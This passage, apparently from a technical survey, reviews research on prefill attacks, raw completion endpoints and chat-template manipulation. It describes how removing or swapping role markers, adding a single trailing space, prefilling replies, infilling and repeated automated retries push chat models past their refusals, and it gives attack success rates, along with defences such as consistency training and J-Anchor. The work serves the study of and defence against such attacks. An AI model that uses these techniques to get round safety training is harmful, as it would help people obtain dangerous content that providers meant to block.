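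Brugere and colleagues used the most effective settings for the weight-editing attacks on each defended model. They did not test an attacker who re-optimises the refusal direction on the defended model, and their prefill attack used the same general kind of opening as the training. They also exclude harmful fine-tuning, which someone with the weights might use to undo the defence.

### Making replies consistent with and without a prefix

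A different approach uses the model's own behaviour as the target. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, start from the idea that a model should respond in the same way whether or not someone has added misleading text. For prefill, the method that worked runs as follows:

1. Give the original model a harmful request with no prefix and record p, its probabilities for the first token of the reply.
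2. Add a prefix and record q₁, q₂ and so on, the trained model's predictions at successive positions along it.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and each q, so that the predictions along the prefix become more like the first prediction without one.

If the original model has a 0.9 probability of starting its refusal with "I", training pushes the probability of "I" towards 0.9 after one, five or twenty prefix tokens, so the model learns to begin its usual refusal at any of these points. A small amount of ordinary refusal training keeps it from drifting towards compliance both with and without a prefix.

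Gautam and colleagues measure the result with the Prefill Attack Rate,

PAR = P(comply | request, prefix) − P(comply | request)

which is the increase in compliance caused by the prefix. It fell from 52% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 36% to 0% on Gemma-3-27B. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.4% to 58.6%.

Three related methods were designed to match the model's internal states over the request instead of its output. These could not work on their own because the request comes before the prefix, so the internal states over it are the same with or without the prefix, leaving no difference to train on. One of the three left the rate at 50% on Llama and raised it to 80% on Gemma.

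A model that complied with 10% of requests both with and without a prefix would have a PAR of zero, so a score of zero does not mean that the model refuses everything. The test also used only 50 fixed pairs of requests and prefixes. Even if none of the 50 attempts succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The requests came from a different dataset from the training requests, which is a useful check, but the attacker did not adapt to the trained model. Elsewhere, for a version trained against a different problem, the paper reports the same change, from 0.49 to 0.87, once as a rise in successful attacks and once as a rise in refusals. One of these is presumably a labelling error, which adds to the case for independent replication.

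### Restoring refusal while the model runs

*J-Anchor* monitors the model's internal activity during a reply and corrects it when signs of refusal fade, without retraining the model. It uses the Jacobian lens, which relates internal activity to words in the vocabulary. Words such as "sorry" and "cannot" define signals for refusal, and words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" define a signal for harmfulness. The method scores each signal by how many standard deviations it is from its average on harmless prompts.

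Under prefill, both signals weakened as the prefix grew longer. The refusal signal fell to the level of a harmless prompt by the end of the prefix, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level. Information that would justify a refusal was thus still present in the model when it started to comply. The defence exploits this difference in three steps:

1. Just before the reply starts, it records the refusal and harmfulness scores. If these are low, it leaves the request alone.
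2. It multiplies the larger of the two scores by a fixed strength to set a target for refusal.
3. At each token of the prefix, it compares the current refusal score with the target and adds back what is missing. Once the model is generating freely, it intervenes only if refusal drops below its original level.

For example, if the refusal score is 1.5, the harmfulness score is 2 and the strength is 3, the target is 6. If the refusal score has dropped to 1 after ten prefix tokens, the correction depends on the gap of 5 between that score and the target.

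Across three models and three sets of harmful requests, short fixed prefixes succeeded 54% to 89% of the time. J-Anchor reduced the success rate to at most 3.8%. For 500-token prefixes, it reduced the rate from 83–94% to at most 2.5%. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the long prefixes still succeeded on 11.5% of requests in one set.

J-Anchor's effect on needless refusals varied by model. On two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rates changed little or not at all, staying at 7.6% and about 23%. Qwen3.5-4B's rates rose from 6.0% to 6.4% on one set and from 11.7% to 17.0% on the other. Accuracy on math problems stayed close to that of the undefended models, although each test had only 100 problems.

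In an ablation, the researchers made corrections in random directions instead of along the refusal signals. Most attacks on Llama still succeeded, as expected if the method works by restoring refusal. On Gemma 4, however, random corrections also reduced the success rate to 0.3%, so the low rate on that model is weak evidence for that explanation.

The main experiments did not include an attacker who had adapted to J-Anchor. Changing the prefix cannot affect whether J-Anchor intervenes, because it makes that decision before processing the prefix. An attacker would have to reword the request until neither score looked suspicious, then add a prefix. J-Anchor also cannot protect a model that people run themselves, because they can leave it out. Its most likely user is a provider that wants to keep offering prefill.

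The reported side effects of INSEP, J-Anchor and Qi and colleagues' training were measured on ordinary requests. These results don't show whether a defended model would still complete a JSON record from its opening brace or resume an interrupted answer. A defence could preserve ordinary chat but impair the continuations customers use prefill for.

### Whether a model can tell that it did not write the text

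A model could also resist prefill by recognising that someone else wrote the start of its response, using clues such as style, content and format. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, tested this with harmless choices, such as between independent games and blockbusters. Harmful requests would have been less informative because a model might object to the content without noticing that someone had inserted it.

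The researchers wrote 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and kept those on which a given model always made the same choice. They then inserted text favouring one of the two options, either as part of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. After the model replied, they asked it whether any of its previous text had been inserted, and counted a correct "yes" as detection. They measured resistance separately, by whether the reply moved away from the inserted position.

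Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted texts that the model identifies and the share of untouched texts that it correctly calls its own. Random guessing scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on where the text was inserted. It detected 9% to 35% of insertions that opposed its preference and never mistook its own text for an insertion. Its highest score, 67.6%, was for inserted reasoning, and this rose to 96% when it could think before answering the question about authorship.

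The inserted reasoning was unusually easy to spot. Because some closed models do not accept text in their hidden reasoning, the researchers put the inserted reasoning between thinking tags in the visible reply. When Opus 4.5 explained how it had detected this text, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly the tags. When it detected text inserted at the start of an answer, it mostly cited an unfamiliar voice.

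The table gives results for all eight models. An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of resistance were ten times as high when the inserted text opposed the model's usual choice as when the text matched that choice.

| Model | Detection of inserted text | Odds ratio for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Above chance | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above chance | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Above chance | 6.5 |
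| Gemini 3 Flash | Above chance | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost none | 8.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Almost none | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-coder | Almost none | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Almost none | 7.8 |

Whether inserted text opposed the model's preference affected resistance about as much in Gemma 3 as in Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Gemma 3 almost never identified the text as inserted. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. When the inserted text was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 identified it but still followed it in 28% of trials, and resisted without identifying it in 12%. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, these figures were 4% and 28%. Rewriting the text in another model's style made the Claude models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Models seem to return to their usual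 preferences whether or not they can say that the text came from someone else.

Detection was more common in transcripts where an assistant had already behaved badly. Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of them, but the researchers had no comparable transcripts that it had written itself, so they could not calculate a false-alarm rate. In other tests, hidden formatting tags left by the testing software affected the answers. When asked only to continue an altered conversation, models rarely mentioned the alteration, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

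When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might have been inserted, its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection of inserted text by 24 to 28. In the tests with complete earlier turns, it also abandoned its own earlier position in more of the untouched conversations (12%, up from 1%). But the prompt also told the model not to let inserted text steer it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of noticing the text from that of following the instruction.

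## What does a raw text-completion endpoint let a caller do?

A raw completion endpoint takes text from the caller, which OpenAI called a "freeform text prompt" for its own endpoint, and returns more text. The input contains no conversation unless the caller writes one, whereas a prefill changes one turn of a conversation.

A raw text-completion endpoint doesn't mark the end of a reply, so the caller usually sets a maximum number of tokens. The caller can also set a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. If the prompt is the title "Rain" followed by "Grey morning, and", the model may finish the poem and then start a second one or add a note about the poet, since either can follow a poem in a book. A caller who wants one stanza can use a blank line as the stop sequence.

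### Base models, tuned models and gaps

The output depends on the model behind the endpoint, and OpenAI has served two kinds through the same one. The base model davinci-002 may not answer a question, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI tuned to follow plain-text instructions, usually will. The instruct model also continues documents readily because its training never tied it to a format with turns.

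A chat model behind a completion endpoint, like the Llama 3 model in vLLM's manual, receives no role tokens but still keeps some of the assistant's manner, as Maczan showed by counting disclaimers.

Some endpoints also accept text that should come after the output. This feature, called fill-in-the-middle, is used mainly in code editors, where the cursor is often partway through a file. Developers train a model for it by splitting documents into three pieces, marking the cuts with special tokens, and moving the middle piece to the end. The model still predicts from left to right, but it has the text from both sides in its context when it predicts the middle.

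If A is the text before the gap, B the text after it and g the missing passage, then by Bayes' rule

p(g | A, B) ∝ p(g | A) · p(B | A, g)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is ordinary continuation. The second favours passages that make the later text likely. If a poem's first line is "Grey morning, and the gutters sing" and its third is "By noon the street is dry again", a plain continuation of line one could go on raining for pages. A good second line has to stop the rain.

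### The chess case

Chess is an unusually clear example of continuation because games have a standard written form. Portable Game Notation (PGN) lists the players and the result, then the moves in order. Given a record that stops partway through a game, a model can play by predicting the next move.

On the day OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at around 1800 Elo. It beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level rated 1700, lost respectably to it at a level rated 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best chat model, had lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even with long prompts describing the board. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had estimated well-prompted ChatGPT's rating at around 1000 Elo.

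Elo ratings turn into expected scores by the formula

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

so a player rated 1800 should take about 99% of the points from one rated 1000. Against opponents rated 1700 and 2000, the same player should take 64% and 24%. Slatton's results fit a rating of 1800, though they don't pin it down.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, sent the model a game record whose heading named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, followed by the moves so far. He then took the model's predicted continuation as the next move. The model made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves.

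Carlini stresses that the model was predicting a game record, not trying to win. He gave it the start of a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model brought out its own king, which is a terrible reply but a common one in games where people play this opening for fun. He also took positions from several thousand chess puzzles and replaced each one's move history with a legal but absurd one that led to the same board. The model solved only about half as many puzzles as it did with the original histories. Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and predicted weak moves to match, or that the strange history may have disrupted its internal representation of the position. A conventional engine would have played the same move whatever the history.

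The gap between this model and chat models puzzled people for more than a year. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct again did far better than the rest. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model received the same query, which cast it as a grandmaster and asked for its next move. The forum user rauno, in *rauno's shortform*, lists the four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

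- large base models can play chess, and instruction tuning destroys the ability;
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games;
- something about the architecture differs between models;
- different types of training data compete with one another.

The winning model was itself tuned, which is evidence against the idea that tuning destroys the ability. Other families also showed a much smaller gap between base and chat versions. As a commenter on rauno's post objected, that comparison may have been unfair to the base models, because they too were given an instruction instead of a game to continue.

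Dynomight's follow-up tests, which Willison (2024) summarises, weakened the idea further. GPT-4o, a chat model, played nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when the prompt included three examples of a position and a legal reply, and had the model repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own. Repeating the moves in effect made the model write out a game record and continue it. The ability had survived chat tuning, but ordinary chat requests had not brought it out.

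Training data probably mattered as well. Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's pre-training included PGN chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been trained on the same games, but this is a guess. GPT-4 was trained on them and still made illegal moves in chat, so the data can't be the whole explanation. These tests don't distinguish between the other two explanations.

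The format still mattered in later work. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave chat models the current board and a list of legal moves on request, but no record of the game. In 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o won once and drew 27 times. On average, models trained to reason won 45.4% of such games and other models won 0.7%. The highest rating in the study was about 758, for OpenAI's o3 on its low reasoning setting. A model that plays by continuing game records had little to work with, so these figures are not direct evidence about the 2023 result.

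The 2023 gap no longer exists, and a caller can now get decent chess from a language model without a completion endpoint. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) reports estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these can't be compared directly with ratings from other tests.

### What callers use continuation for

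The caller in the chess example doesn't describe a task because the document implies it, and the same approach works for other kinds of document. A caller who wants a plausible local newspaper report from 1974 can write a masthead, a date and a headline, and let the model continue. A chat model asked for the same report tends to write as an assistant imitating a journalist, perhaps with an introduction and a tidy ending. Researchers who simulate survey answers or forum arguments have a similar reason to prefer continuation, since they want the spread of things people write rather than an assistant's account of it.

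Few-shot prompting also relies on continuation. The caller writes several inputs with their outputs, then one more input, and the model extends the pattern. The examples can be sample conversations, as in Lin and colleagues' work, entries in a translation table, or labelled complaints. Chat interfaces also accept examples, either inside one message or as invented earlier turns.

Some endpoints will also score text that the caller supplies, without generating anything. The log-probability of a passage is the sum over its tokens,

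log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A raw text-completion endpoint can let a caller compare the probabilities of texts the caller supplies. Suppose a poem could end in either of two ways, each two tokens long. If the model gives the tokens of one ending probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, that ending has a probability of 0.2. If it gives the other's tokens 0.1 and 0.9, the probability is 0.09. The caller learns that the first ending is more likely, even if sampling would have produced neither. Evaluators use this to compare fixed answers to a question. An interface that reports probabilities only for tokens the model generates can't do it directly.

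### Variety in base and tuned models

People who write fiction with language models often complain that tuned models produce the same few things. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) measured this by comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tuned versions ranged from one with only supervised fine-tuning to Meta's own chat model.

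Each model gave 1,500 answers when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The tuned models favoured 7, and their divergence from an even spread was roughly ten times as large or more. In sequences of ten numbers, the base models most often produced three repeats, as a truly random process does. Every tuned model most often produced none, which is the same mistake people make when they try to look random.

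In games such as rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can guess your next move wins. West and Potts had the models play against a program that read their probabilities and countered the most likely move. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models. In the hiding game, the model picks a spot to hide in and the program searches one spot.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
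|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only (Tulu) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Preference tuning (Tulu) | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Random play would average 0 in rock-paper-scissors and about 71 in hide and seek, so even the base model was far from ideal.

There is less evidence on poetry, from only four contests with five poems per model, and all the models come from one family. Human judges compared four-line poems from the base model and two tuned models on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, judging originality, pleasantness and preference separately. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality, one for preference and none for pleasantness. Their median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08),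 which suggests how training on human preferences could make writing blander.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses a router to switch between a base Llama 3 model and its tuned version during generation, aiming for both diversity and quality. On NoveltyBench, a test of how many distinct answers a model gives, this pair clearly beat two tuned models that used the same router. Its long stories varied more in where the plot turned and in emotional intensity than those from the tuned model alone, at comparable quality. This setup needs a base model, which a completion endpoint serving only a tuned model doesn't provide. Sending plain text to a tuned model may recover some variety, since the chat template itself seems to reduce it, but the changes that tuning made to the weights remain.

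### Safety without turns

A base model has no safety tuning to bypass, and the two that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to most harmful instructions without any attack. West and Potts say their results don't justify releasing large, untested base models to the public.

If the endpoint serves a tuned model and converts typed markers into role tokens, the caller can reproduce a prefill exactly, and the success rates that Struppek and colleagues measured on open-weight models should carry over. Blocking prefill only in the chat interface would then achieve little. If the endpoint treats the markers as ordinary characters, the caller can't reproduce a prefill this way, but the prompt also lacks the format in which the model learned to refuse.

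OpenAI also prefers structured messages because they help against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it is only supposed to process, such as an email. In a single string, the developer's instructions and the email have the same status. Role tokens separate them, provided outsiders can't type those tokens. OpenAI says only that the structure "helps lower the risk" and gives no measurements.

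Fill-in-the-middle deserves separate tests because the caller fixes the end of the passage as well as the beginning. Take invented numbers again. Suppose a model would refuse 99% of the time given only the earlier text, and suppose the later text is a thousand times likelier after compliance than after a refusal. By the formula above, the chance of compliance rises from 1% to

(0.01 × 1000) / (0.01 × 1000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91

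A refusal doesn't fit in the gap. Real models only approximate this rule, and safety training on infilling could change the outcome, so the calculation justifies measuring the risk but can't replace the measurement. Refusal rates measured in chat wouldn't reveal this risk.

### Continuation through ordinary chat

A caller can also ask a chat model to continue a text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with published books and four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked for an exact continuation. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book's text.

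Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated attack that retried the request in randomly altered forms until one worked. They then measured near-verbatim recall,

recall = m / |B|

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m counts only words in long passages that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. A passage had to contain at least 100 matching words to count, which makes coincidence a very unlikely explanation. The table shows the best run of each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

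| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusal | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

This book was an extreme case. The researchers tried thirteen books, most of them chosen because an earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. Most runs recovered 10% or less of the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, including *1984*. The control was a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and no model could continue it.

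The settings differed for each model, so the table doesn't rank them by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the text. GPT-4.1's low figure therefore partly reflects its refusals, and the text was still in the weights. Further training can also restore such recall.

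The standard test for memorisation gives a model 50 tokens of a document and checks whether it produces the next 50. This works well on base models but poorly on chat models, which, Ahmed and colleagues note, don't usually complete a sentence just because a user has typed the start of it. With the Llama base model, where researchers control how each token is chosen, the earlier study could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening, and get the same text every time. Through a chat interface, similar extraction took an explicit instruction, many calls and, for two models, an attack to get past their refusals.

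When a user asks a model to recite a novel, the instruction makes it hard to distinguish assistant behaviour from continuation. The model is acting as the assistant by doing what the user asked, but its output is also what a base model would have written. Continuation does not always involve recall. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage long enough to count as recall, and instead wrote new scenes with the book's characters and much of its plot.

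## What changes when the caller can alter the chat template?

A raw completion endpoint drops the chat template. Editing the template changes less, because the caller keeps the conversation and alters only the markers around each message or the point where the sequence stops. Even small edits can matter, because some of what a chat model learns in post-training seems to depend on the markers used in that training.

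### Who controls the template

On a hosted chat service, the provider controls the template, and the caller can't change how the provider's software turns messages into tokens. With a downloaded model, the user can edit the template, which is a text file that usually comes with the weights. On a self-run server, the operator chooses the template and can decide whether callers may change it.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, has two settings that control how the sequence ends. `add_generation_prompt` adds the assistant's header after the last message, so the model starts a reply. Without it, the sequence ends with the user's turn. `continue_final_message` leaves the last message unclosed, so a final assistant message becomes a prefill. The library rejects a call that turns on both, because a sequence can't end both inside one message and at the start of the next.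 The caller can also replace the template entirely.

vLLM's server accepts the same two settings with each request and adds the assistant's header by default. A request can include its own template too, but recent versions refuse it unless the operator has started the server with an option to trust such templates. Templates are short programs in a language called Jinja, and a malicious one can tie up the server, so there is an ordinary security reason for refusing them as well.

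Controlling the template does little to stop users from adding turns if they can type the role markers themselves. A role token has its own ID in the vocabulary, and the model processes it differently from the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens. A provider can therefore encode each user's message as plain text and add the real role tokens afterwards. OpenAI's public tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when a text contains the characters of a special token. Hugging Face's tokenizers normally convert those characters into the real token. An operator who inserts users' messages into a template and then tokenizes the result may let users open and close turns, unless the operator changes that default or strips the markers first.

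### Removing or replacing the markers

Jiang and colleagues gave the name ChatBug to the weakness that follows from a format that binds the model but not the user. They exploited it in two ways. One, message overflow, is response prefill under another name. The other, format mismatch, keeps the message m and changes or deletes everything around it:

x′ = b′ ⊕ r₁′ ⊕ m ⊕ e′ ⊕ b′ ⊕ r₂′

They sent eight models the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set, and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to judge the replies. The table gives attack success rates. The last column shows the rate for the most successful of three kinds of prefill.

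| Model | Normal template | No markers | Another model's markers | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | Not possible | Not possible | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | Not possible | Not possible | 83.1% |
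| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | Not possible | Not possible | 48.1% |

Deleting the markers weakened refusals in all five models where it was possible. Replacing them had much less effect on Mistral and the two Llama models, which mostly kept refusing in a format they had not been tuned on. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training can transfer from one template to another. Operators can't rely on this transfer, because Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were exceptions.

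Jiang and colleagues report a higher failure rate when they count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. On that measure, Vicuna without markers failed 90.6% of the time. More than half of those replies were apparently neither refusals nor harmful. Some may have continued the request, as a base model might, though the rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Jiang and colleagues also found that removing the markers made a given harmful reply about 10¹⁰ times more likely over its first ten tokens, averaged over 50 instructions. This is equivalent to making each token ten times more likely. The increase doesn't imply that the model will usually comply, because a reply with an original probability of 10⁻¹³ would still have only a one in a thousand chance.

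Removing the markers also made other attacks succeed more often. GPTFuzzer, which generates deceptive prompts automatically, succeeded against Llama 2 on 7.3% of requests with the normal template and 83.3% without markers. For ArtPrompt, which disguises sensitive words as pictures made of characters, the rate rose from 5.8% to 94.0%. A safety test that always uses the normal template would not detect these increases.

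The most effective defence was to train Vicuna on examples of both attacks. After 20 passes through the data, format mismatch attacks never succeeded and prefill attacks succeeded on at most 6.4% of requests. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, which rates helpfulness in conversation out of 10, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this drop significant because it took Vicuna from about the level of Llama-2-70b-chat to below that of Llama-2-7b-chat. After only five passes, the score was 6.15, but requests in another model's markers still succeeded 33.3% of the time, hardly less than before training. Two simpler defences, a safety reminder in the system prompt and a change to how the model picks tokens, lowered the score to 6.07 and 5.93 respectively, and most prefill attacks still succeeded. These results come from one small model, and the test attacks were of the same kinds as the training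 attacks.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Struppek and colleagues' 2026 study effectively replicates the prefill half of ChatBug on a large scale with newer open-weight models. The format-mismatch rates lack that support, and developers may since have trained their models on requests with missing or unfamiliar markers. The 50% for Llama 3 is therefore not a reliable estimate for a current model.

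### One extra space

The edit can be as small as one character. While running another experiment, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, accidentally left a space at the end of Vicuna's template, after the assistant's header, and found that the model answered harmful requests. They then tested eight open model families on 100 AdvBench instructions:

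| Model | Normal template | One space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The rate of replies counted as harmful also rose in larger models, from 1% to 72% for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and from 12% to 93% for the 13-billion-parameter Guanaco. The study counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. This method would have considerably inflated Jiang and colleagues' figures, but here a manual check of 80 replies agreed with the automatic label in 74 cases.

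Tokenization explains this effect. Tokenizers usually store a space as part of the next word, so a space is rarely a token by itself. Lin, Brown and colleagues tokenized 10,000 web documents and found that a lone space most often came before a number. A model therefore tends to predict a number after a lone space. A number at the start of a reply suggests a list of steps, which is less likely to lead into an apologetic refusal. None of the models started a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did once the space was added.

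Llama 2 already tended to generate a space as its first token, so a space added by the caller changed little. To test whether this tendency protects a model, Lin, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 harmless examples, adding a space before each reply for one copy. The attack succeeded on 23% of requests to the copy trained with spaces and 99% of requests to the other. Punctuation marks still worked on the copy trained with spaces, so the training had made it more resistant to an added space but not to stray tokens in general.

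Since the space comes after the assistant's header, it is also the shortest possible prefill, with k = 1. It fits the shallow-alignment account unusually well because it has no meaning, expresses no agreement to help, and only makes the usual first words of a refusal less likely.

An operator could easily make this mistake. Only five of the eight model families came with a template configuration on Hugging Face, so people who ran the other three had to find or write the template themselves. A trailing space is hard to see, and ordinary use might not reveal it, since Mistral's score on school mathematics problems fell only slightly when the space was present. These rates, like ChatBug's, describe models that are now old, but checking the exact tokens that a self-run server sends to its model takes a few minutes.

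### Where the model may decide to refuse

Deleting the markers damaged Llama 3 far more than replacing them did. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of what the markers do. The study examines the template region, the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so these are the first fixed tokens that can carry information about the request. Leong and colleagues hypothesise that safety training teaches models to judge the request there, as a shortcut, and to rely too much on the result.

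They first measured attention, the mechanism that lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. For each head, they calculated how much attention the last token before the reply gave to a region, and how this changed when the request was harmful:

δ = α(harmful) − α(harmless)

In six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the heads whose attention shifted most tended to shift it from the request towards the template region. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful.

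Attention alone doesn't show that the model uses what it reads, so Leong and colleagues intervened:

1. They ran a harmless request with the same number of tokens as a harmful one and saved the information that each head could read from each position.
2. They ran the harmful request and replaced that information in one region, either the request or the template, with the saved version.
3. They measured how far this moved m, a score for the model's inclination to comply, from its value on the harmful request towards its value on the harmless one.

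As a share of the full distance, the effect is

effect = (m_patched − m_harmful) / (m_harmless − m_harmful)

If m is −2 for the harmful request, 6 for the harmless one and 4 after the replacement, the effect is 0.75. Replacing the template region's information in a few important heads had a large effect, while replacing the request's information had little. For most models, the gap between the two effects stayed wide however many heads were changed.

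The request still matters. When the experimenters overwrote it, the template tokens already contained information from the harmful version, and they kept that information. The result shows that, by the time the reply starts, information about the request reaches it through the template tokens. The harmful and harmless requests also differed in topic, so the replacement changed more than harmfulness.

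When Leong and colleagues continued the replacement in the template region while the model wrote its reply, the model complied with unaltered harmful requests about as often as it did under three published jailbreaks, or more often. The Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of the jailbreaks, also complied under this intervention. It requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be done through an API. But ordinary jailbreaks had similar effects inside the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, successful jailbreaks weakened the signs of harmfulness throughout the template region, while in failed ones these signs recovered in the middle layers.

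If the judgement happens too early, repeating it later should help. Leong and colleagues monitored the reply using the direction in the model's internal activity that marked harmful requests in the template region. Whenever the signal passed a threshold, they strengthened it to trigger a refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, the success rates of the three jailbreaks fell from 89.3%, 62.3% and 94.3% to 0%, 5.7% and 11.9%. On Llama 3 8B, one jailbreak had never worked, and the other two fell from 29.6% and 56.6% to 3.1% and 16.2%. They regard this as a proof of concept, since the shortcut stays in the weights, and they don't claim that every safety-tuned model has the shortcut.

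The account fits shallow alignment well, because a judgement made just before the reply would mostly affect its first few words. It may also explain why deleting the markers does harm, although Leong and colleagues altered the information the markers carried rather than removing them. But Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused almost as reliably with another model's markers, so the judgement can't depend on the exact tokens in its own template. Perhaps anything that looks like a boundary between two speakers is enough.

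### Having the model write the user's part

*Magpie* also depends on where the template stops. It gives a chat model only the opening of a user's turn, and the model writes the user's request. To make training data, the same model then answers each request in the complete template. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 3 million such pairs and Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced 1 million. Writing the requests took 2% to 3% of the time, and answering them took the rest. At cloud prices, 1,000 pairs cost $0.12 with the smaller model and $1.10 with the larger, or roughly $360 and $1,100 for the two sets.

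The requests resemble what people ask chatbots. More than half of the larger model's requests were for information, and the next most common were for creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Llama Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. If a system prompt describes an assistant for mathematics, the model writes mathematics questions, because a user of that assistant would probably ask those. In longer conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model sometimes stopped writing as the user, and needed a system prompt to keep it in that role.

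To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 filtered pairs from the larger model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model compares two answers, the new model beat GPT-4 Turbo 25.1% of the time after a correction for length. Meta's own chat version, tuned on more than 10 million examples, won 22.9% of the time, and the best result from the other public instruction sets was 14.6%. On school mathematics, the new model scored only 47.9%, against 71.7% for Meta's version. Adding 150,000 generated problems in mathematics, code and reasoning raised this to 63.1%.

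The comparison between 300,000 examples and 10 million makes the method look better than it is, because the pairs came from models that had already been through Meta's tuning, and the new model inherited the benefits indirectly. The result still shows that a chat model has learned a good deal about what its users' requests look like, and that anyone who controls the template can extract this knowledge with little effort. Few hosted chat services would allow this, because their software always supplies a user message and the assistant's header.

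### Variety without the template

The template also affects how varied a model's answers are. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. With the chat template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science. With the instruction alone, they also covered sport, health, politics and other subjects.

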